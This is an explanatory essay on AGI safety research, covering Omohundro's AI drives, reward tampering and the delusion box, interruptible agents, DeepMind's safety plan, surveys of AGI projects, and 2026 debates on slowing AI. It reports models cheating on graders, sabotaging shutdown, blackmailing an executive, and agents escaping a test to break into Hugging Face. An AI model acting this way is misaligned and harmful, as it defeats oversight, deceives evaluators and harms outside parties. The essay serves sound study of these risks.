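Goertzel wrote in 2010 that the Scary Idea would be harmful if more people believed it, and that he was glad so few did. Legg, by contrast, told Kruel in 2011 that too few people were aware of the risk. He also said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might be panicking in secret, which could start an arms race. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) responded to Bostrom's book, which Goertzel called "celebrated". By Goertzel's account, Bostrom wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps to restrict the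 work to a small group of government-approved researchers.

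## What did AGI researchers contribute to the theory of safe AI?

When Goertzel and Muehlhauser debated in 2012, each conceded that he lacked a rigorous argument. Researchers at the AGI conferences had already begun making arguments, some of them mathematical, with explicit assumptions. Nearly all of these arguments concern incentives, meaning what an agent with a given goal would have reason to do if it planned well.

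### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro presented the best known of these arguments at the first AGI conference, and Bostrom later developed his work. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

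His example was a robot that only wants to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his ten minutes at the conference, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however people built the system.
2. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so it will study itself carefully and try to improve.
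3. When its goals conflict, it has to weigh them. Others can exploit it if it does so inconsistently, so it will move towards a single utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.
4. It judges plans by its present utility function, so it will protect that function. An agent that loves books would not let anyone give it the goal of burning them.
5. The robot plays no chess once someone has switched it off, so it will resist.
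6. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will try to acquire them, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts.

Omohundro illustrated the third step with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who would therefore drive in circles forever. But this step supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because an agent that always lets people switch it off can also have consistent preferences, as long as it ranks obedience above chess. The robot resists being switched off because Omohundro assumed that it cares only about chess.

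He named three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function could refer to its own stored value and reward the agent for changing it. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them.

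In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that some audience members stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him over his argument about AI drives, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

### How general is the argument?

The claim about goal preservation has the clearest formal support. At AGI-16 Tom Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues proved a version of it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list the three assumptions it needs:

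- The agent has a model of the world and judges predicted futures by its current utility function.
- It can predict how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour.
- The utility function does not itself favour such changes.

Many learning programs fail at least one of these. Agents that do not model their environment, such as AIQI, fail the first. Wang's NARS arguably fails it too, because the goals it derives can come to outweigh its original ones.

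The best-known formal result on self-protection is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of five final states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a random reward. Shutdown will be the best state one time in five, so 80% of such agents have a reason to avoid it. With 100 final states, the figure is 99%.

The calculation assumes that goals are chosen at random and that shutdown counts as a single outcome. If an agent cares what happens after it is shut down, it might distinguish as many futures with shutdown as without, and the imbalance would disappear. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found a bias towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later, but no bias towards survival.

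Hutter's own theory of AIXI is another exception. AIXI treats death as a reward of zero forever. If it earns $-0.1$ a step, it can expect $-10$ from another 100 steps and 0 from dying, so it prefers to die. Adding 1 to every reward makes the same 100 steps worth 90, so it prefers to live. Everitt and colleagues describe a proposal to use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent clever enough to find a way to destroy itself would do so. These results depend on how AIXI's mathematics is interpreted. Some of its hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of experience, and the missing probability can be read as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and question that reading, since the missing probability could equally represent ignorance about what comes next.

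Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the more basic objection that showing power is useful for most goals doesn't show that most agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals and harm another.

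Omohundro has a partial answer, since he said only that drives appear unless someone counteracts them, and scruples like Thorstad's about banks would counteract them. The two disagree about how likely AI developers are to instil such scruples, and no theorem about ideal agents can settle that. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim about power but thinks it may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals, people often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

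### The delusion box

In the same talk Omohundro discussed wireheading, named after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize its win counter can increase the counter without winning any games. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining utility in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

At AGI-11 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed why that is difficult for an agent that knows the world only through its inputs. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The agent supplies the box's program. They considered four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they maximise:

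| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Yes | It can write in the maximum reward every time |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged by its observations | Yes | It can fake the observations sooner than it can do the job |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes | It can make its input trivially easy to predict |
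| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible explanations of the world | Not consistently | It learns nothing from data it wrote itself |

Suppose honest work earns the first agent 0.9 a step and tampering earns 1. Over 1,000 steps that is 900 against 1,000, so an agent that maximises reward tampers. If it isn't sure that the box exists, it risks wasting its effort. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will start using the box, at the latest, once its probability for the box's existence is above

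$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is its average reward for honest work. With $\bar r=0.9$ it has to be about 91% sure, and with $\bar r=0.5$ only 67%. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that honest work would earn a full 1 if there were no box.

Ring and Orseau's second result suggests that a machine that gives itself imaginary rewards may not be harmless. They let the environment alter the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the agent with a delusion box receives the maximum reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival.

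For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step from the box, plans 1,000 steps ahead, and faces a 1% chance at each step that someone will switch it off for good. It can expect a total reward of about 100. If it could remove that danger by going ten steps without reward, it would get 990. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways it might make itself safe.

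The two researchers could not prove all their results rigorously, so they called them "statements" supported by "arguments". The equivalence with a survival agent also holds only for an agent that already knows how its environment works. They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best suited to AGI. This is hard to accept as safety advice, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to avoid a harmful experiment on people if it cannot predict the result.

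### Value learning and model-based utility

Two proposals from the same period change how an agent values $h$, a complete history of its actions and observations. A reinforcement learner adds up the rewards:

$$V(h)=r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_m.$$

Daniel Dewey thought this was the wrong goal to give a machine, because people want many things and none of them is a reward signal. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), another AGI-11 paper, he replaced the sum with

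$$V(h)=\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

Each $U$ is a candidate utility function, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that it is the right one given the history $h$. The agent plans as AIXI does, but it doesn't maximize a number in its input, so it gains nothing simply by changing such a number to 1.

Suppose a household robot assigns a 70% probability to its owner wanting quiet and 30% to her wanting the floor vacuumed. If satisfying her wish is worth 1, keeping still has an expected value of 0.7 and vacuuming 0.3. If asking her first reduces the value only slightly, asking has an expected value of nearly 1, so the robot asks.

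Dewey's formula takes $P(U\mid h)$ as given, so the designers still have to specify what counts as evidence of what people value, which is much of the original problem. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares lists open questions about learning values from labelled examples.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes another difficulty, which is that an agent learning values already has some, and these can give it a reason to manipulate the learning. For example, an agent might think it equally likely that its owner wants an easy job, from which it could get a utility of 10, or a hard one, from which it could get only 2. Asking the owner honestly gives it an expected utility of 6, but asking a leading question that always gets the answer "easy" gives it 10. Armstrong found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to utility functions. Roughly, the agent must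 not be able to shift those probabilities in a direction it can predict, but he warned that this might be too restrictive for more general agents.

Hibbard's proposal, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), was a direct response to Ring and Orseau. His agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from both its observations and its actions. It then values the states of the world that the model describes, instead of the observations themselves. In simplified form,

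$$V(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u(z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the world's hidden states and $u(z)$ is how good that history is. If a cleaning robot covers its camera with a picture of a clean floor, its observations improve. But its model includes the act of covering the camera, so it still puts a high probability on dirt, and the robot gains nothing.

Designers still have to identify "dirt" in a model that the agent has built for itself. Hibbard suggested writing specifications that would match the right objects in the learned model. This may work for floors but is much harder for something like human welfare. The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard replied to that concern in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, giving the example that he might shoot himself in the head if he mistook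 a pistol for a hair dryer.

Despite such proposals, Yampolskiy concluded in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of capability. Everitt and colleagues are more favourable to Hibbard, reporting that agents with a model and a preprogrammed reward function are much less prone to seizing their reward. But an agent that learns its reward function while it operates may have an incentive to influence the data it learns from. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because fixing the goal in advance makes it harder for the agent to corrupt but also harder for people to correct if they got it wrong. Letting the agent check what it learns against several sources considerably reduces the incentive to influence the data.

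### Agents that accept interruption

By 2014 there were enough proposals for dealing with the risk of catastrophe from AGI that Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy wrote a long survey of them. They sorted the proposals into actions by society (such as regulation), external constraints on an AGI, and internal designs meant to make it safe. Dewey's and Hibbard's work belongs in the last group, as does most of the later work by Hutter's students and collaborators.

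In 2016 Orseau, by then at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford studied how people can interrupt a learning agent without distorting what it learns. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, someone switches the robot off and carries it inside.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sorting earns a reward of 0.6, a completed trip outside earns 1, and a trip interrupted because of rain earns nothing. If it rains half the time, trips outside earn 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from this average will stay in even on dry days. A robot that could block its off switch might learn to do that instead.

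Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Sarsa, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of a step from what the agent did next, including anything a person forced it to do. Q-learning uses the best thing the agent could have done next, so its estimate for the trip stays at 1. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning does not learn to avoid interruptions, and that Sarsa can be made to share this property with a small change. They also extended the result to a version of Hutter's ideal agent. The proofs require that interruptions leave the agent enough opportunity to explore.

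Q-learning has this property because it calculates as though it will always be free to act as well as possible later, so it also does not satisfy the second assumption behind goal preservation. A system that accurately understood people and off switches would not calculate this way, so designers would have to give it some other reason not to interfere.

Everitt and colleagues describe a proposal from researchers at Berkeley that relies on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth $-10$. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case is true and can stop the plan, leaving the decision to her is worth $0.6\times10=6$ on average, so the agent lets her use the off switch. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$,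 this value falls to $6-10e$, and the agent overrides her when $e$ is above 0.4. Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault that the agent would override her in this case.

The 2018 review also compares the research agendas of MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Specifying values and keeping an agent correctable were on more than one agenda, so by then the frontier laboratories were working on questions from the AGI conferences. Hutter now works at Google DeepMind.

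### Do language models behave this way?

The agents in these papers work out which action leads to the best result and then take that action. A language model's design doesn't require it to calculate expected reward, and it receives rewards only during training.

That process can still produce tampering. If, under the method DeepSeek published for training models to reason, seven of eight attempts do honest work and earn a reward of 0.9 while one tampers and earns 1, the average reward is 0.9125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The tampering attempt then gets an advantage of $+2.65$ and each honest one $-0.38$. Because the method divides by the standard deviation, these advantages would be the same if honest work had earned nothing. But if none of the eight attempts tampers, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about tampering. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast,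 could reason its way to the box once it suspected the box existed.

Tests have borne out the prediction about tampering. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% at a larger set of other tasks. The model could see the scoring program in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. When METR asked it to write a faster program, o3 found the answer that the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the grader's timing. The September 2026 issue of a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covers more recent cheating by DeepMind mathematics agents.

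These findings weaken Thorstad's argument that the moral understanding of language models will protect people from badly specified goals. He mentions that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether cheating of this kind matched what users wanted, it answered no every time. A model can correctly identify behaviour as wrong and still engage in it if training has rewarded it.

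Models also differ from ideal reward maximisers in ways that matter for safety. In November 2025 Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. An agent that only maximised reward would have had no reason to change its behaviour when told this.

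The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret. In July 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, but in only seven when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

This behavior resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, since o3 can't solve more problems once the computer is shut down. But researchers at DeepMind suspected that o3 resisted because the prompt left unclear which instruction took priority. They repeated the test with a prompt that gave the shutdown priority, and o3 complied every time. Palisade later found that some other models, including Grok 4, sometimes resisted even clear instructions. The chess robot would resist shutdown regardless of its instructions, so a result that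 depends this much on wording suggests a model with several competing goals, much as Thorstad describes.

Another Anthropic experiment, from June 2025, fits Omohundro's explanation even less well. Models acting as a company's email assistant learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Many models still took harmful action when the replacement would pursue the same goal. An agent that valued survival only as a means to its goal would have had little reason to resist being replaced. The models may have been imitating stories about threatened machines, and the scenario left them few other ways to respond.

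There is less direct evidence about acquiring resources. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a web-retrieval task and were using the board to communicate with one another. They had taken over someone else's useful resource, as Omohundro would have predicted, though on a much smaller scale than the power-seeking that worries people.

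## Do AGI projects act on safety and security?

By 2017 researchers had written a good deal about how an AGI might go wrong, but nobody had systematically checked what the people building one were doing about it. Seth Baum, who had helped run the AGI-09 survey, directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which researches threats to civilisation. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active project and found 45, in 30 countries. Corporate projects tended to say that they wanted to benefit humanity, while academic projects tended to say that they wanted to advance knowledge and were less likely to be active on safety.

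### The 2020 survey

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the apparent growth since the previous survey came from a better search, which added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a code-sharing site) and suggestions from readers. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 were already active in 2017. The corrected count rose from 70 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020.

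The survey drew on websites, papers and press articles, mostly in English, read between June and September 2020. It counted a project as active if the project had published anything since 2018, even a blog post. It left out deep learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI, so its list includes DeepMind and OpenAI alongside OpenCog, NARS, AERA and some one-person hobby projects.

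They sorted the projects by how they dealt with safety:

| Engagement | Meaning | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges the issues but has no dedicated efforts | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | Argues that the concerns are wrong or misguided | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | Published too little to judge | 39 | 38 |

Only a quarter of the projects in 2020 were active on safety, and almost nothing had changed in three years. The count of four dismissive projects is probably too low, because a project that acknowledged some safety issues but dismissed others went into a higher category. Susaro, a British company, counts as engaged, for example, even though it considered the risks implausible if people build AGI correctly.

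Companies and universities differ less on safety than the survey's summary suggests. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with five of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more academic project had mentioned safety, the academic share would have been higher. The gap was larger between projects with different stated goals. Eleven of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals (55%) were active or moderate, compared with four of the 11 with purely intellectual goals (36%), including NARS.

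Public statements are also a poor guide to what happens inside a project, because a team may work on safety without writing about it and a company can praise safety on its website without assigning anyone to it. For example, only three projects in the survey gave profit as a goal, though 45 belonged to for-profit companies. The count also gives every project the same weight, though the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest and both worked on safety, so projects that did some safety work probably accounted for a larger share of AGI research than of the project count.

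### Military connections

Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections in nine of the 72 projects, counting even slight links. Most of the nine, including ACT-R, LIDA and Sigma, had received research grants from US military agencies. The links were more practical for Cyc, which had worked for US defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism analysis, and for Soar, whose spin-off company advertised military applications. Two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had collaborated with a military medical academy.

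Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. That is only mildly reassuring, since a government would probably keep such a programme secret. They could rule out military links for just two projects: AERA, whose team openly rejects them, and the Human Brain Project, whose European funding restricts it to civil uses. They could not tell whether the other 61 had military links.

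### Google DeepMind's plan

After ChatGPT, the safety debate focused mainly on the companies with the most capable models. In 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, asked 51 experts whether such companies should adopt each of 50 safety practices. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.54 among the companies' own staff and 1.16 among academics. Nearly everyone wanted companies to assess a model's risks and test it for dangerous abilities. However, the researchers chose whom to ask, and it is much easier for companies' staff to agree with a practice than for companies to follow it.

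Google DeepMind published a more concrete plan in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Legg, Everitt and Turner, who had all done theoretical work on ideal agents, helped to write it. It divides the risks into four areas:

- Misuse: a person gets the system to do harm that its developer did not intend.
- Misalignment: the system does something that it knows its developer did not intend.
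- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: many people, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, although no single one is at fault.

The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment. It leaves mistakes largely to ordinary engineering precautions such as testing, and it leaves structural risks to laws and institutions that no single company controls.

To prevent misuse, DeepMind proposes to test each model for dangerous abilities. If a model has them, the company would restrict who can use it, monitor its use, and train it to refuse harmful requests. The company would also have to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because a thief could run the model without these restrictions.

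Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. First, they try to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge work that is too complex for them to check alone. Second, in case the training fails, they treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Omohundro's chess robot would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, but these restrictions would leave it fewer ways to do so.

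DeepMind's plan assumes that, for the foreseeable future, developers will keep building frontier systems within the current paradigm. Someone could accept this forecast while doubting that the paradigm is enough for AGI. DeepMind makes the assumption because it considers it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, and it wants measures that a company can quickly add to its existing methods. If AGI came from a design like Hyperon or NARS instead, the plan's advice about training would mostly not apply, but its advice about access and monitoring still would.

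### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got past this kind of second line of defence. During a cybersecurity evaluation, they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

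According to Fortune, the agents were trying to steal the answers to the evaluation. If so, they sought a high score in a way the evaluation did not allow, as research on reward tampering had predicted.

The victim noticed before OpenAI did, and this failure of monitoring is more worrying than the escape itself. DeepMind accepts that a model may try to do something its developer did not intend, and its approach relies on the developer to notice.

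OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His admission is strong evidence about the state of the research, because he has inside knowledge of OpenAI's methods and saying this does not obviously benefit the company.

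### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of companies building frontier AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By August there were 1,376, and Deseret News (2026) reports that at least a quarter signed anonymously.

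Deseret News describes the letter as a request to slow down until people are sure they can control the models. The passage it quotes is more cautious, warning that abilities might grow faster than people can understand or control and that society "may need the option to buy time". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, also stresses that it asks for the groundwork for a future intervention, not for one now. That wording probably won more signatures, since people who disagree about whether AI is already too dangerous can still agree that they want to be able to slow it down.

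The signatories want governments involved because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports they urged Washington to back an international framework. Such a framework would need a way to verify that everyone was slowing down at the same time. Without verification, each company would have a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating.

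Amodei went further in September in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could report problems that outsiders would never see, but agreeing to admit them does not commit a company to slowing down.

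OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework centred on a stronger government safety institution. According to Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, its message is to keep pushing and win the race without being obnoxiously aggressive. Some politicians want to go much further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

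### Goertzel and the AGI Society on slowing down

AGI-26 opened in San Francisco the day before the letter came out. Ten days earlier, the conference had announced a partnership with a large network of AI developers, The AI Collective (2026). In the announcement, Goertzel said he hoped the partnership would "accelerate and smooth" the spread of AGI research from a small niche to a much broader community. The AGI Society describes itself there as promoting the study and design of AGI and publicising diverse views about the future of intelligence, which does not commit its members to any particular pace.

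When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Ben Goertzel (2023) argued in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* for opening it up instead. In 2026 the podcaster Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, asked him what he would do with a dial that could double the speed of everyone's research. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he thinks he would still reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government.

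The strength of this reason depends on how likely Goertzel is to build AGI first. If a large company is ahead, speeding up development brings that company's AGI sooner and leaves less time for others' safety research. His second reason doesn't depend on who wins. He thinks humanity is already in danger from nuclear and biological weapons, and that a beneficial AGI might be the only way to escape it. But he declined to estimate how large the danger is, so nobody can say whether it justifies the extra risk of hurrying.

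He described himself as "more d/acc than e/acc". In the technology industry, the slogan "e/acc" stands for faster progress in general, and "d/acc" for faster progress that keeps technology decentralised and favours defence. He expects the most dangerous period to be between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments and other groups would try to use the new systems for their own ends.

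Two days after Amodei's essay, Goertzel (2026) replied in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that much of what the worried researchers say is reasonable. He agreed that the risks are real and that people are developing AI without adequate care. But he thought that sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism, because company leaders assume that they must be the ones to control AGI.

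The suspicion is fair, since a coordinated slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead. But a proposal can be right even if it benefits the person making it, and Goertzel's own position is open to the same suspicion. That year he was recruiting investors and managers for OpenBGI, a new organisation meant to build the first AGI in the open.

### What the OpenCog, NARS and AERA teams propose

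GCRI's second survey lists both OpenCog and NARS as engaged on safety. Their teams have mostly written about how to raise an AGI, in line with the views Goertzel and Wang defended in 2012.

That year Goertzel and Joel Pitt published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, with examples from OpenCog. They thought no method could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to make one more likely. For instance, they recommended giving the system a stable hierarchy of goals and ethical teaching suited to its stage of development. They also wanted the first rounds of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved. Their ninth way was to develop advanced AGI soon, before people who care less about ethics have the computing power to build it by brute force.

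In 2015, Wang and Thórisson, who lead NARS and AERA, wrote *Safe Baby AGI* with Jordi Bieger. They repeated Wang's argument that no design can guarantee safety, and added that a new AGI would start out fairly harmless, like a baby, giving people time to educate it.

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), by Thórisson and two colleagues, gives the most specific safeguard. A system like AERA should change itself only through small, provisional, reversible additions, and should keep rating them as it gains experience. Suppose a kitchen robot adds a rule that it can clear a table faster by sweeping everything into one bin. After breaking some glasses, it rates the rule poorly and drops it, leaving the rest of its knowledge unchanged. This works when harm is small and shows up quickly, but it would not help with a rule whose first bad result is a disaster.

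All three designs have an advantage over large neural networks because they store knowledge as explicit statements or models. A person can follow a chain of inference in NARS and find the belief that led to a bad decision. Tracing decisions this way would become harder with millions of beliefs, and the advantage does not extend to any language model that Hyperon uses as a component.

These papers are proposals and don't report tests on a system capable enough to be dangerous, because the teams don't have one. Frontier laboratories have learned a great deal from watching models cheat, but nobody has been able to find out whether a well-educated NARS would cheat too.

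### Should AGI code be open?

In 2020, 33 of the 72 projects had published code, five offered it on request, and 34 offered none. The 33 include every project that had published at least some AGI code, so some may not have released a complete system.

*OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (Goertzel) argues for developing AGI openly because, if a single faction can capture the technology, one almost certainly will. Goertzel's main example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit that promised openness and, in his view, yielded to financial interests once its software began to work. He says people should not trust any one party, including him, with the first AGI. OpenBGI therefore plans to have a foundation with "irrevocable governance" over its mission and open code, and a separate company to do business.

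He admits that openness has risks but says that a rational analysis "pretty quickly" shows that closed projects in a geopolitical arms race are worse. The article doesn't include the analysis.

The main argument on the other side is that nobody can recall a system once people have copied it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each group with a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With ten groups, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is about 1%. With 1,000 groups it is

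$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

Open release would also remove most of DeepMind's protection against misuse. A company cannot restrict access to a model that anyone can download, and it cannot monitor people who run the model on their own computers. Those people can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Bostrom added in 2017 that open code could make the race to AGI closer by giving everyone the same starting point. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend nearly six months on safety tests and still finish first. If it publishes its code and the rival is then only two weeks behind, it has less than two weeks for tests if it wants to stay ahead. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues found the same effect in a mathematical model of such a race, as Fitzgerald and colleagues explain.

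Goertzel can reply that many of the 1,000 groups would have good intentions and could use their own systems to defend against the dangerous ones. He told Shapira that cooperating minds solve more problems than competing ones, and he expects superintelligent systems to merge into something between a mind and a society. This reply works only if defence is about as easy as attack. With an engineered virus, defenders would have to stop every attempted release, because an attacker needs only one to succeed.

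His account of values raises another problem for his position. He believes he has a reasonably rigorous argument that an AGI that starts out compassionate, with the right architecture, will probably stay compassionate as it improves itself. He has also tried to show that an AGI that starts out selfish would become kind, but he has not convinced himself. If the starting values matter that much, it also matters who sets them, and open code lets anyone do so.

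The argument about power is still strong, because a government or company with sole control of a superhuman system might be impossible to remove. Capture could therefore be as irreversible as publication. But there are options between open and closed. Outsiders can inspect a system without receiving a copy, which is the idea behind Amodei's embedded evaluators, and several governments could share control of a system. The experts in Schuett's survey also leaned towards saying that companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe enough, though this ranked only 37th of the 50 practices by average agreement.

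Publishing the code of OpenCog or NARS does little harm for now, because neither system is powerful, and it lets other researchers check the work. Publishing would become a problem if either system began to succeed. A project following the conditional rule would then stop publishing until it had tested the system, but OpenBGI's foundation could not stop if its irrevocable governance includes a duty to publish.

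### Does confidence in current methods lead to more safety work?

GCRI did not ask projects whether they thought known methods were enough for AGI, so this cannot be answered directly from its data. There is some evidence about sceptics. Fitzgerald and colleagues list Bringsjord, the logician from the AGI conferences, among people who dismiss the risk because they think AI will never be able to outsmart humanity. Someone who believes that has little reason to work on containing AI.

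Researchers who are confident in current methods have more reason to work on safety and security, because they expect the danger sooner and think they know what kind of system they have to make safe. In 2011 Legg thought safety research faced a chicken-and-egg problem because nobody knew how an AGI would work. The plan he helped to write in 2025 avoids this problem by assuming that the current paradigm continues.

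The same confidence can also be a reason to hurry. Goertzel writes in the OpenBGI article that he believes he knows how to build a human-level AGI that will be broadly beneficial. If he is right, waiting only delays the benefits. OpenAI's leaders have made some of the boldest claims for current methods. The company does extensive safety research, but its agents also carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

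How much a project works on safety probably depends more on its money and staff than on what its members believe. OpenAI and DeepMind can assign whole teams to safety, and they have capable models to study. Thirty of the 72 projects in 2020 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and a group of that size can hardly spare anyone for safety, whatever it thinks of its own methods.
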